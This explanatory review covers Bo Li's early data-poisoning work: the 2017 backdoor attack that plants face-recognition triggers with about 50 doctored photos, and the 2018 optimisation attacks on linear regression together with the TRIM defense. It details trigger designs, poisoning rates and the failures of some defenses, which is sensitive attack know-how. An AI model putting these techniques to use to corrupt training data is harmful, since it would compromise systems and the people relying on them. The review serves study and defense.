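# Bo Li and collaborators' early data poisoning papers: the 2017 backdoor attack and the 2018 attack on regression

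## Data poisoning and how Bo Li came to study it

Bo Li is a computer scientist who studies the security of machine learning. In 2017 and 2018 she co-wrote two papers on data poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering examples in its training data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that adding around 50 doctored photos to a training set of some 600,000 can make a face recognition system give a name the attacker chose whenever a photo carries a certain hard-to-notice pattern. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) showed how poisoned data can ruin the predictions of linear regression, a basic statistical method, and proposed a defense called TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model on the data points it already fits best.

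### How training data shapes a model

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The training examples each pair an input, such as a photo or a patient's record, with the right answer. A program adjusts the parameters until the model's answers on those examples come close to the right ones. The model's behaviour on new inputs follows from the examples, not from rules that someone wrote down.

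A classifier picks its answer from a fixed list of labels, as when a door camera matches a face to one of a company's employees. A regression predicts a number, such as a house price or a dose of medicine. Linear regression uses the formula f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of input values, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. Training chooses the w and b that minimize the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between predicted and true values, often plus a penalty for large weights.

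The simplest regression shows how whoever supplies the data can change the result. Suppose a model ignores its inputs and predicts the same rent for every flat in a street. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the reported rents. If nine honest reports say 1,000, the model predicts 1,000. Adding one false report of 11,000 doubles the prediction to 2,000, because squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight.

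Many systems learn from data that outsiders supply. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that an attacker may only need to open a user account. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of VirusTotal, an online service that collects suspicious files. Security companies train detection models on its reports, and attackers can submit reports too. Chen and colleagues worry more about insiders, since one dishonest member of a data collection team could slip in a few dozen photos.

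### Kinds of attack and attacker

Poisoning happens before or during training. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker alters the input and leaves the model alone. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by misspelling a telltale word. The spammer could instead poison the filter by sending junk mail full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam.

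Some poisoning attacks, called availability attacks, make a model's predictions worse across the board until the system is useless, as when someone floods a restaurant guide with random ratings. Others, called integrity attacks, cause chosen errors and leave other predictions correct, as when a restaurant owner invents customers to lift one listing. The 2017 paper's backdoor attack is an integrity attack because the model behaves normally except on inputs that carry the attacker's trigger, the pattern or object that activates the backdoor. The 2018 paper deals with availability attacks.

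Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model, while a black-box attacker lacks some or all of that knowledge. A bank engineer who can open the files behind a loan model could mount a white-box attack, while a loan applicant who has to guess how the model works would be limited to a black-box one. Black-box attackers vary in how much they know. Jagielski and colleagues' black-box attacker still knows the learning algorithm and the input features, and collects a substitute for the real training data. Chen and colleagues' attacker starts with much less, knowing neither the model nor any of its clean training data.

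Jagielski and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the share of the training set that the attacker controls. If an attacker adds p poisoned samples to n clean ones, the rate is p/(n + p). (Their formula has a misprint, with n where p should be.) For example, adding 25 fake reviews to 100 real ones gives a poisoning rate of 20%, because the full set has 125 reviews. Some papers report p/n instead, which is 25% in this case, so rates from different papers may not be directly comparable.

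### Poisoning research before 2017

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley (2006) classified attacks on learning systems and set out a range of defenses. Intrusion detectors and spam filters had by then begun to rely on machine learning. Two years later, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) poisoned a real spam filter, SpamBayes. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. A more focused attack stopped victims from receiving particular emails. The paper thus gave early examples of both availability and integrity attacks on the same software.

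Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) took the next step in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, using mathematics to choose the poisoned points. They attacked a classifier that separates two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. A poisoned point affects the model only through training, so testing each possible small move of the point directly would mean retraining the model every time. The attacker can avoid this because a fully trained model satisfies certain equations, known as the KKT conditions, from which the attacker can work out approximately how the parameters would shift if the point moved. The attacker then moves the point in the most harmful direction, retrains, and repeats. Other researchers extended the technique to other kinds of model in the next few years. Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the victim's training data, which they called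 "generally, an unrealistic assumption", though they noted that a similar data set could be used instead and that the assumption gives a worst case.

This work left gaps because most of it concerned older, simpler models rather than the deep neural networks that had taken over image recognition. Most of it also assumed that the attacker knew a great deal and could poison a large share of the training data. Chen and colleagues cite 20% of the training set as a typical amount. The spam filter attack needed only 1%, but even 1% of 600,000 photos is 6,000, far more than one insider could add unnoticed.

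Poisoning attacks on regression had also received little study, though more than the 2018 paper suggests. In 2015, Huang Xiao, Battista Biggio and others published an attack that covered LASSO, a form of linear regression whose penalty pushes many weights to zero. Jagielski and colleagues treat it as an attack on classification, adapt it as their baseline, and describe themselves as the first to consider poisoning linear regression under different adversarial models. Their other claim, to the first *systematic* study, is fairer, since the paper compares several attacks and defenses.

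### From Vanderbilt to Berkeley

Li received her doctorate from Vanderbilt University in 2016. Her thesis, *Secure learning in adversarial environments* (Li, 2016), covers both evasion and poisoning. It treats the contest between a learning system and its attackers as a game in which the defender chooses a learning method based on how the attacker is likely to respond. She had been publishing on classifiers that face adversaries since 2014, mostly with Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Vanderbilt, according to dblp's *Bo Li 0026* page. An undated notice for a talk lists her as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Michigan, which would fit between Vanderbilt and her next position. She was a postdoctoral researcher with Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2017 to 2018, then joined the faculty of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign that year, according to UChicago's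 *Bo Li* page.

How she came to the subject is less well documented. The Amazon Science profile *Finding — and preventing — vulnerabilities in machine learning models* reports that she concentrated on cryptography and other system security as an undergraduate, and that growing interest in artificial intelligence during her doctorate led her to study its weaknesses. The profile also says she did her doctorate at Berkeley, but Vanderbilt's record of the thesis contradicts this, so its account deserves some caution.

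### Fake users in a recommender system

Two earlier papers led directly to the 2017 and 2018 papers. The first, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016), presented attacks on the kind of system that recommends films. Li and Yining Wang of Carnegie Mellon University contributed equally, and their coauthors were Aarti Singh, also of Carnegie Mellon, and Vorobeychik.

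Such a system works on a large table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty because most people have rated few films, and the system predicts the missing ratings. It assumes that a few underlying tastes explain most ratings. Each user i gets a short list of numbers u_i, each film j gets a list v_j, and the predicted rating is the dot product u_i·v_j. Training finds the lists whose predictions best match the known ratings.

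The attacker adds fake users, each of whom may rate only a limited number of films and only within the normal range. Li and colleagues wrote the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximize:

- For an availability attack, it is the sum of the squared changes in the predictions for cells that the real users left empty.
- For an integrity attack, it is a weighted sum of the predicted ratings of chosen films.
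- For a hybrid attack, it is μ₁ times the availability goal plus μ₂ times the integrity goal. A negative μ₁ describes an attacker who wants to promote one film and disturb everything else as little as possible, so as to leave a "light trace".

The attacker starts with random fake ratings and trains the recommender on real and fake users together. The attacker then uses the KKT conditions to estimate how changing each fake rating would affect the goal, shifts the ratings in the direction that helps, and brings any that leave the permitted range back within it. The attacker then retrains the recommender and repeats the process.

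This version does the most damage, but its fake users pick films at random, unlike real people. A standard statistical test (a paired t-test) could tell the two groups apart. Li and colleagues therefore built a second version that also favors fake ratings close to each film's real average. Raising a setting called β makes the attack stronger but the fake users less ordinary-looking. The method adds random noise at every step so that it produces a variety of plausible users instead of settling on one extreme solution.

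Li and colleagues tested both versions on MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. Both did more harm than fake users with random ratings and were better at moving the rating of a chosen film. With β at 0.6, the disguised version was slightly less effective, and the t-test no longer separated fake users from real ones (p-values above 0.7, against below 0.05 for the undisguised attack). This is modest evidence of stealth, because the test looked only at which films people had rated, and failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Li and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the system, which they defended as a way to measure the worst case. For defenses, they offered only suggestions, such as watching for unusual correlations in the ratings. *IndirectAD* (2025), a paper on promoting items in recommender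 systems, still cites their work.

### A regression that discards suspicious points

The second precursor, *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017), is about defense. Its goal was a regression method that holds up when an attacker knows the clean data and the training algorithm and can add a fixed number of points of any kind. Chang Liu and Li, both at Berkeley, wrote it with Vorobeychik and Northeastern University's Alina Oprea. A first version, *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, went online in August 2016, weeks after the date on Li's thesis, so she was already working on the problem when she finished her doctorate.

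The method has two stages because data with hundreds of input features usually vary in only a few independent ways. The first stage finds those few directions in spite of the poison. The second fits a regression along them while leaving out the most suspicious points. For that it uses a short loop. Let n be the number of clean points and n₁ the number of poisoned ones:

1. Pick n of the n + n₁ points at random.
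2. Fit the model to those points.
3. Measure the model's error on every point, including the ones left out.
4. Keep the n points with the smallest errors and refit.
5. Stop when the selection no longer changes.

TRIM rests on the same idea. A poisoned point has to lie far from the trend in the clean data to distort the model, and that distance makes it detectable. If the attacker moves it closer to escape removal, it does less harm. Liu and colleagues formalized this in a theorem that bounds the extra prediction error in terms of the noise in the clean data and the ratio n₁/n. The bound is zero when the clean data contain no noise and clean points outnumber poisoned ones.

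The theorem applies only to a version of the method that finds the best possible selection of n points, which takes exponential time. The five-step loop is fast but can settle on a worse selection. Liu and colleagues report that random starts usually came close to the best selection in their tests, though this isn't guaranteed. The defender also needs at least a lower estimate of how many points are clean. In experiments on synthetic data and on web traffic logs from a large company, where the task was to spot malicious domains, the method was faster and more accurate than earlier robust regression methods.

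The same paper, which appeared at a workshop on 3 November 2017, ends its discussion of earlier poisoning attacks by noting that how to poison a deep network end to end "still remains open". Liu and Li, two of its authors, took up that problem next and co-wrote the backdoor paper, which followed in December.

### Who wrote the two papers

Li is not the first author of either main paper. Xinyun Chen, Chang Liu, Bo Li, Kimberly Lu and Dawn Song, all at Berkeley, wrote the 2017 backdoor paper and are listed in that order. Chen and Li had already written a 2016 paper with Vorobeychik about retraining classifiers to resist attack.

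The 2018 regression paper was by Matthew Jagielski, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, at Northeastern University in Boston; Chang Liu and Bo Li, at Berkeley; and Battista Biggio, at the University of Cagliari and the Italian company Pluribus One. Oprea, Liu and Li had written the 2017 robust regression paper with one other researcher, and Biggio was first author on the 2012 attack on support vector machines.

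## The 2017 backdoor attack on face recognition

Chen and colleagues set out to show how little an attacker needs to get past a face recognition system. In one of their examples, an office uses cameras instead of badges. The attacker wants the system to identify them as an employee who is allowed to open most of the doors, and can influence it only by slipping photos into the training set.

### The attacker's position

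The attacker doesn't know the model or its clean training data and can add only a small number of poisoned samples. Each one carries the target label, here the employee's name. The trigger, which Chen and colleagues call the backdoor key, should be hard for anyone looking through the training photos to notice.

Chen and colleagues judged each attack mainly by its success rate, counting a triggered photo as a success only if the model gave the target label a probability above 0.85. They also checked that the model stayed accurate on ordinary photos, because a drop in accuracy would alert its owner. Finally, they tested wrong triggers, such as another pair of glasses, and none activated the backdoor.

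### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a single photo k, such as a portrait of the attacker. Each poisoned sample is that photo with a little noise:

clip(k + δ)

Here δ adds a random amount between −5 and 5 to every colour value, and clip keeps each value between 0 and 255. A person can't tell the copies apart, but their pixel values differ.

The other three strategies use a pattern that can go on anyone's photo. In Blended Injection, the pattern covers the whole image like a watermark. If x is an ordinary photo, k the pattern and α the blend ratio, the new image is

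αk + (1 − α)x

For example, with α at 0.2, a colour value of 100 in the photo and 200 in the pattern gives 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. The attacker can use a low ratio in the training photos, which someone might inspect, and a higher one at test time, when a stronger pattern works better. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. The noise is harder to see at the same blend ratio.

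Blended Injection requires the attacker to edit the image that the system receives, which someone standing in front of a camera can't do. Accessory Injection instead pastes a pair of glasses onto the face in each poisoned photo. It replaces only the pixels under the glasses, so the attacker can later wear a real pair to trigger the backdoor.

Pasted glasses are plainly visible in the training photos. To make them less noticeable, Blended Accessory Injection applies the blending formula only to the pixels that the glasses cover, with α set to 0.2 in training and 1 at test time. The glasses are therefore faint in the training photos, but the attacker later appears with fully visible ones.

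### How many photos the attacks needed

The experiments used YouTube Aligned Faces, a collection of stills from online videos. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They kept the training photos separate from those used for testing and for making poisoned samples. Their main model was DeepID, a nine-layer network that they trained from scratch. When trained on clean data, it correctly identified the person in 97.83% of the test photos.

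| Trigger | Blend ratio in training | Blend ratio at test time | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photo plus noise | – | – | 5 | 100% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 115 | 83.00% |
| Random pattern | 0.2 | 0.2 | 115 | 53.74% |
| Random pattern | 0.2 | 0.5 | 115 | 97.43% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 1 | 1 | 57 | around 90% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | over 90% |
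| Black-frame glasses, large | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | 7.25% |
| Black-frame glasses, medium | 0.2 | 1 | 115 | 22.13% |
| Any of the glasses | 0.2 | 1 | 577 | over 90% |

The single-photo attack worked in all ten trials, both on the photo itself and on 20 new noisy copies of it. The test images differed from the poisoned ones only by noise too weak to see, so memorizing one picture was enough for the attack to succeed. The experiment doesn't show that a new photo of the same attacker, in another pose or light, would also work.

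The random pattern reached 97.43% only when the attacker made it much stronger at test time than in training. At the ratio used in training, the same 115 samples gave 53.74%. Later work supports training with a faint trigger and attacking with a strong one. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (2022), found that a backdoor learned from a faint pattern also responds to stronger versions, while one learned from a strong pattern responds poorly to faint versions.

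The abstract's figure of "around 50" poisoned samples comes from the 57 used with the glasses, and it holds for only some of them. With faintly blended large black-frame glasses, the attack almost completely failed at 57 samples. Chen and colleagues had to use 577, still only about 0.1% of the data, before every pair of glasses passed a 90% attack success rate. They suggest that the sunglasses worked better because sunglasses cover more of the face. This fits with *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers for image classifiers, which found that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate.

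The attacks reduced accuracy on ordinary photos only slightly. Accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98% in the tests with glasses. The lowest accuracy for the blended patterns was 95.59%, after Chen and colleagues added 1,154 Hello Kitty samples.

### Why so few samples can be enough

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, helps explain these results. The 57 poisoned samples make up about 0.01% of the training set, but they are all labeled with one person's name. The dataset averages about 468 photos per person (600,000 divided by 1,283), so the poisoned samples make up roughly 11% of the photos with the target's name (57/(468 + 57)).

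The poisoned share of the target's photos is the one that matters because training draws 90 photos of each person in every pass through the data. About 10 of the target's 90 would be poisoned. If the attacker picked someone with only 100 photos, about 33 of the 90 would be poisoned.

Figures in Wu and colleagues' supplement are consistent with this. They blended a Hello Kitty image at a ratio of 0.2 into pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten equal classes. Poisoning 50 pictures, equal to 1% of the size of the target class, gave an attack success rate of 56.11%. Poisoning 250, or 5%, raised it to 93.30%. The comparison with the 2017 attack is loose because the data, model and settings all differ.

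The trigger is also easy to learn. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tracked training step by step and found that networks usually fit the poisoned samples sooner than the clean ones. They attribute this to the poisoned samples all pushing the parameters towards the same label, while the clean ones push in many directions. The link between one fixed pattern and one label is also simpler than the link between a face and a name.

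### The test with real glasses

Chen and colleagues then tried the attack with photos that had not been digitally edited. Five friends each posed from five angles in black sunglasses and again in red-framed reading glasses, which produced 50 photos.

Each friend in turn played the attacker. The poisoned samples were the 20 photos of the other four wearing the same glasses, plus up to 180 images digitally edited to blend in faint glasses. The training data therefore didn't include the attacker's face. Chen and colleagues found that this version of the attack needed both the real photos and the edited ones to work.

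With the sunglasses, the attack succeeded 100% of the time for two of the five people after 40 poisoned samples, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. It worked less well with the reading glasses. After 80 samples, it succeeded on at least one of each person's five test photos, or 20%. Chen and colleagues argue that one working angle is enough to be a threat, which is reasonable if the system allows repeated attempts. The test shows that the attack can work in front of a camera, but it included too few people and photos to estimate how often it would.

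### Three defenses that failed

The first defense was to count the photos under each name and look for a name with suspiciously many. This didn't help because the counts were very uneven even before the attack.

The second was to look for outliers. Chen and colleagues averaged all the training images, measured each image's distance from that average, and removed the farthest 5%. This would throw out some 30,000 images, yet it caught none of the poisoned ones. They ran the test on only two of the four strategies, the single photo and the faintly blended glasses. The test was also crude because it compared raw pixels, and a faint pair of glasses changes those far less than a different background or lighting does.

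The third was to start from a model that had already learned from clean data. VGG-Face is a 38-layer network that its developers had trained on 2.6 million photos of celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept the first 37 layers as they were and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned data. The effect depended on the trigger:

- The single-photo attack still needed only 5 samples for 100% success.
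- The faintly blended purple sunglasses needed 1,154 samples to reach 95.12%, while 57 had been enough to pass 90% on DeepID.
- Hello Kitty needed 1,154 samples to reach 92.70%. With the same blend ratios, 230 had given 95.70% on DeepID.
- The random pattern became easier to plant, with 11 samples giving 99.86%.

The real glasses worked about as well as before. Clean pretraining meant that some attacks needed roughly five to twenty times as many poisoned examples, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't count on that.

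### BadNets and the question of priority

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described backdoored neural networks in *BadNets* in August, four months before Chen and colleagues wrote that they were introducing "a new type of attacks, called backdoor attacks". Gu and colleagues, too, planted their backdoors by adding mislabelled images with a trigger. In one experiment, they put the equivalent of a yellow Post-it note on pictures of stop signs, and the model classified more than 90% of them as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

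The main difference is the attacker's position. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a model or downloads a finished one. Their attacker runs the training and can change any setting, which they sometimes had to do to make the attack work. They also used much more poisoned data, and reported as a strength that their attack on a handwriting model succeeded with "only 10%" of the training set poisoned. Chen and colleagues' attacker has no control over the training process and adds a few dozen photos to the training set.

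Chen and colleagues cite BadNets as concurrent work, and their narrower claims hold up better. They say they were the first to plant a backdoor with few samples and no knowledge of the model or data, and the first to make one work in the physical world through poisoning alone. In their supplement, Wu and colleagues credit BadNets as the first work on backdoor learning and treat the blended attack as an extension of it. That is fair given the dates, but calling the attack an extension understates how different the two threat models are.

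### Wrong labels and clean-label attacks

The 2017 attack hides the trigger, but every poisoned photo visibly shows one person under another person's name. Someone who went through the roughly 525 photos labeled as an average target would find 57 photos of other people among them. The attack therefore relies on nobody checking the labels, which is plausible for a collection of 600,000 images but less so for a company with a few hundred employees and a careful administrator.

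Clean-label attacks remove this weakness. The best-known early example is *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled image so that it looks the same to a person, but the network represents it internally much like another image, the target. After training, the model tends to give the target the poisoned image's label. This attack has no trigger and affects only the chosen target, and the attacker needs to know the model. It therefore avoids incorrect labels but loses much of the realism of the 2017 threat model.

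Other clean-label attacks keep the trigger. SIG, which Wu and colleagues tested, lays a faint wave pattern over images of the target class without changing their labels, so the attacker can use only images that really belong to that class. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, as many images as the target class contains. SIG reached 92.60% success, but the model's ordinary accuracy was only 87.01%, compared with 96.47% under the blended attack.

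### How later defenses fare

Chen and colleagues knew of no working defense against their attack. Truong, Jones and colleagues, from Western Washington University and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, later reported that a simple one often works. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), they planted backdoors in three kinds of network using two sets of images and four triggers, then trained each network a little longer on a smaller set of clean images. The attack's success rate, which had ranged from 6% to 90%, fell to between 2% and 18%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

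VGG-Face learned from clean data first and poisoned data last, while Truong and colleagues finished with clean data, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Their method requires images that the owner can trust. It also did not always work against strong triggers that cover the whole image, as the Hello Kitty and random patterns do.

Comparing defenses across papers is difficult. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) warned that inconsistent experiments had made such comparisons misleading. BackdoorBench is an attempt to fix this by running many attacks and defenses under the same conditions. The 2024 edition covers 20 attacks and 32 defenses, with 11,492 pairings of the two, and Wu and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in August 2025. One of their measures, the defense effectiveness rate, is

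(drop in attack success − drop in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

where any drop below zero counts as zero. A perfect defense against an attack that always works scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5.

Most defenses scored well against BadNets. The blended attack was much harder to remove, and most defenses scored low against it on all four data sets. Wu and colleagues conclude that "this classic method is still a strong baseline" for testing defenses. One likely reason is that some defenses look for a different kind of trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small patch that switches every image to the same label, while the blended pattern is spread over the whole picture.

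The 2022 supplement reports results for the blended attack on a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, with 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 99.72% of the time. Retraining on clean images cut this to 7.24%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 96.47% to 41.36%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defense that tries to isolate the samples the model learns fastest and make it unlearn them, left the attack's success rate at 99.81%. By the formula above, retraining scores about 0.69 and Anti-Backdoor Learning about 0.50. Wu and colleagues did not tune the defenses for each model, so better settings might have improved the results.

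They also found that attacks with more poison can be easier to defend against, because the poisoned samples stand out more. They list defending against low poisoning rates as an open challenge. That challenge is relevant to the 2017 attack, whose experiments with 57 samples used about a tenth of the benchmark's lowest rate, 0.1%.

Li later worked on defenses as well. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which she co-wrote, the defender trains many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, and then trains a detector to tell them apart by their outputs on chosen inputs. The detector can check a finished model without access to its parameters, but it does not remove the backdoors it finds.

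*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which Li also coauthored, presents a defense that trains many models on copies of the training set, each with different random noise, and takes a vote of their predictions. The vote provably stays the same if the trigger changes the images by less than a certain total amount. This guarantee suits faint triggers better than a full pair of sunglasses, and training so many models takes a lot of computation.

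Attackers have adapted too. Several defenses assume that, inside the model, poisoned images form a separate group from clean images with the same label. BackdoorBench includes Adap-Blend, a version of the blended attack that other researchers redesigned to break this assumption. Conditional backdoors stay inactive until someone performs a particular operation on the model. According to *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), no single defense yet resists both conditional and traditional backdoors.

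## The 2018 attack on linear regression and the TRIM defense

While the 2017 paper dealt with backdoors, Jagielski and colleagues studied availability attacks on linear regression and designed a defense against them.

### The attack as two nested problems

The defender fits the model to n clean points and p poisoned ones without knowing which are which. The attacker looks for the p points that make the fitted model as inaccurate as possible on clean data:

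choose D_p to maximize W(D′, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimizes L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters (w and b), D_tr is the clean training data and D_p is the poisoned points. L is the defender's training loss, which is the MSE plus any penalty on large weights, and W is the model's error on a clean data set D′. One problem is nested inside the other because the attacker can't evaluate a set of poisoned points without working out which model the defender would fit to them. All features and y values lie between 0 and 1, and the poisoned points must stay in that range.

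To find out which way to move each poisoned point, Jagielski and colleagues use the same shortcut as the 2012 attack on support vector machines. At the best fit, the gradient of the loss, ∇_θ L, is zero. It must still be zero after a poisoned point's features x_c have moved slightly and the model has adjusted. This gives

∇_{x_c}∇_θ L + (∇_{x_c}θ)ᵀ ∇²_θ L = 0

The attacker solves this for ∇_{x_c}θ, the rate at which the parameters change as the point moves, then combines it with the rate at which W changes with the parameters to find the most harmful direction in which to move the point.

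A model that predicts the mean of its data shows why this works. Its fit is optimal when the differences between the prediction and the N data values add up to zero. If one poisoned value rises by 0.1, the prediction has to rise by 0.1/N to keep the sum at zero. With five data values, the prediction rises by 0.02, which the attacker can calculate without refitting the model.

The attacker first copies random training points and gives the copies y values far from the true ones. As in the 2012 attack, the attacker then moves one point at a time and refits the model after each move, until the error stops growing.

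Earlier attacks on classifiers fixed each poisoned point's label and moved only its features, since a label such as "spam" can't change by a small amount. In regression the label is a number, so Jagielski and colleagues move a poisoned point's features x_c and label y_c together. For regression without a penalty, following the gradient moves y_c in the same direction that the poison has already moved the model's prediction at x_c.

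### A faster attack from summary statistics

The optimization attack is much slower than the statistical attack, StatP. On the house price data, the optimization attack took 337 seconds against ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, and 408 seconds against LASSO, while StatP took about a tenth of a second. StatP needs only the ability to query the model and estimates of the training data's mean and covariance (how the features vary together).

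StatP draws random points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, then rounds every feature to 0 or 1, because the most harmful points tend to lie at the corners of the allowed range. Finally, it computes the model's prediction at each point and sets y to 0 or 1, whichever is farther from the prediction. If the model predicts 0.3, for example, StatP sets y to 1.

StatP usually did less damage than the best optimization attack, though it did 11% more on the loan data with LASSO. It also depends on the model being linear. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) tried it on a neural network at a 10% poisoning rate, and the MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Real data rarely lie in the corners, so a flexible model can fit the poisoned points there and the real points elsewhere.

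### How much damage the attacks did

Jagielski and colleagues used three public data sets: Warfarin doses for 5,700 patients, loans from the Lending Club platform, and sale prices of 1,460 houses. They took 1,400 records from each and trained on a third of them. They tried poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. At 20%, the training set had about 117 poisoned points and 467 clean ones.

Their baseline was the 2015 attack by Xiao and others, adapted to regression. It starts each poisoned point at 1 − y, moves only x, and maximizes the loss on the clean training data. The new attack can instead start from 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1, move y as well, or maximize the error on a separate validation set. OptP is the name for whichever combination worked best on a given model and data set. These are the MSEs for LASSO at a 20% poisoning rate:

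| Starting y | What moves | Error maximized on | House prices | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y (baseline) | x | training data | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Rounded | x | training data | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| 1 − y | x and y | training data | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| Rounded | x and y | training data | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| 1 − y | x and y | validation data | 0.369 | – |
| Rounded | x and y | validation data | – | 0.0376 |

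The paper's headline figure, an error 6.83 times the baseline attack's, comes from dividing an error of 0.369 by one of 0.054. On the house data, moving y made almost no difference when the attacker maximized the training loss. The large gain came from moving y and using validation data together. On the loan data, the best attack reached only about 1.4 times the baseline's error. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loan data were harder to poison because a straight line fitted them poorly even before poisoning.

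The largest increase in MSE over an unpoisoned model was a factor of 155.7. Because the MSE squares the errors, that corresponds to typical errors about 12 times as large.

The attacks also worked when the attacker built the poison from a substitute data set instead of the real training data. In ten of twelve tests, the resulting error was between 0.89 and 1.30 times that of the original attack. The exceptions were both OptP attacks on house prices, with ratios of 0.48 for ridge and 1.78 for LASSO.

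In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), Wen, Zhao and colleagues changed the attacker's goal to maximizing the loss on clean and poisoned points together. They report errors up to four times those of the 2018 attack. Oprea co-wrote both papers.

### The Warfarin case study

The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, varies widely between patients. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. In an experiment that used a data set and affected no patients, Jagielski and colleagues compared the doses the model recommended before and after an OptP attack at a 20% poisoning rate.

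With LASSO, the median change was 139.31%. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a rise of that size would bring it to about 72 mg. A tenth of patients had changes of at least 358.89%. Ridge regression did worse, with a median change of 150.99%. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half the patients still had changes of 75.06% or more.

The results table shows that three quarters of patients had their doses changed by at least 93.49%. The paper's introduction mistakenly describes the change for these patients as "an average of 93.49%", but the figure is a quantile.

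A fifth of the data is a lot for one attacker to control. Müller and colleagues tested a poisoning rate of 2%, noting that the Warfarin data came from 59 contributors who each supplied 1.7% on average. Their attack, Flip, keeps the features of realistic points and moves the target value y to the far end of its allowed range. The median error across seven kinds of model rose by about 30%, and the number of patients with an acceptable dose (within 20% of the correct one) fell by 21%. The damage is much smaller than in the 2018 case study, but one dishonest contributor could plausibly cause it.

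### How TRIM works

TRIM uses almost the same loop as the 2017 robust regression paper. The defender must supply n, the number of clean points. TRIM first fits the model to n random points. It then selects the n points with the smallest residuals from the whole set and refits the model to them, repeating these two steps until the loss stops falling.

The idea of trimming is older still. According to *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Distributions via Iterative Trimming* (2020), Rousseeuw introduced least trimmed squares in 1984. Jagielski and colleagues say their contribution was to apply trimming to regression with penalties in the presence of an attacker, and to show that it works on real data.

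For example, a model that predicts the mean might be fitted to four clean values (0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26) and one poisoned value of 1.0. The mean of all five is 0.384, far from the clean mean of 0.23. If TRIM starts with the last four values, their mean is 0.43. The residuals are then 0.23, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.17 for the clean values and 0.57 for the poisoned one. TRIM drops the 1.0, refits, and gets 0.23. The next round keeps the same four values, so TRIM stops.

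TRIM always stops, because the loss never rises from one round to the next and there are a finite number of ways to choose n points. Wen and colleagues point out that this could take exponentially many rounds in theory. In the 2018 experiments, it took at most a few dozen.

### What TRIM guarantees

Let α = p/n, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, with α below 1. Suppose TRIM finds the best possible solution, meaning the n points and the parameters θ̂ that together have the lowest loss. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

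1. The n clean points are one of the available choices, so the best solution's loss is no higher than L(D_tr, θ*), the loss of a model trained on clean data alone.
2. At most αn of the chosen points are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. Call (1 − α)n of these D′.
3. Squared errors are never negative, so the total over D′ is no larger than the total over all n chosen points. Dividing by (1 − α)n instead of n raises the average by at most a factor of 1/(1 − α).

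Together these give

MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ L(D_tr, θ*) / (1 − α)

The result holds for any clean data and any choice of poisoning points. With α = 0.2, which corresponds to a poisoning rate of 16.7%, the error on D′ is at most 1.25 times the clean model's loss. At a poisoning rate of 20%, α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

The guarantee applies only if TRIM finds the best solution, which it may not do. Suppose the example had a second poisoned 1.0 and TRIM had to keep four of the six points. If it started with 0.24, 0.26, 1.0 and 1.0, the mean would be 0.625. Those same four points have the smallest residuals, so TRIM would stop there, although most other starts lead to 0.23. A defender could reduce this risk by running TRIM from several different starts and keeping the result with the lowest loss.

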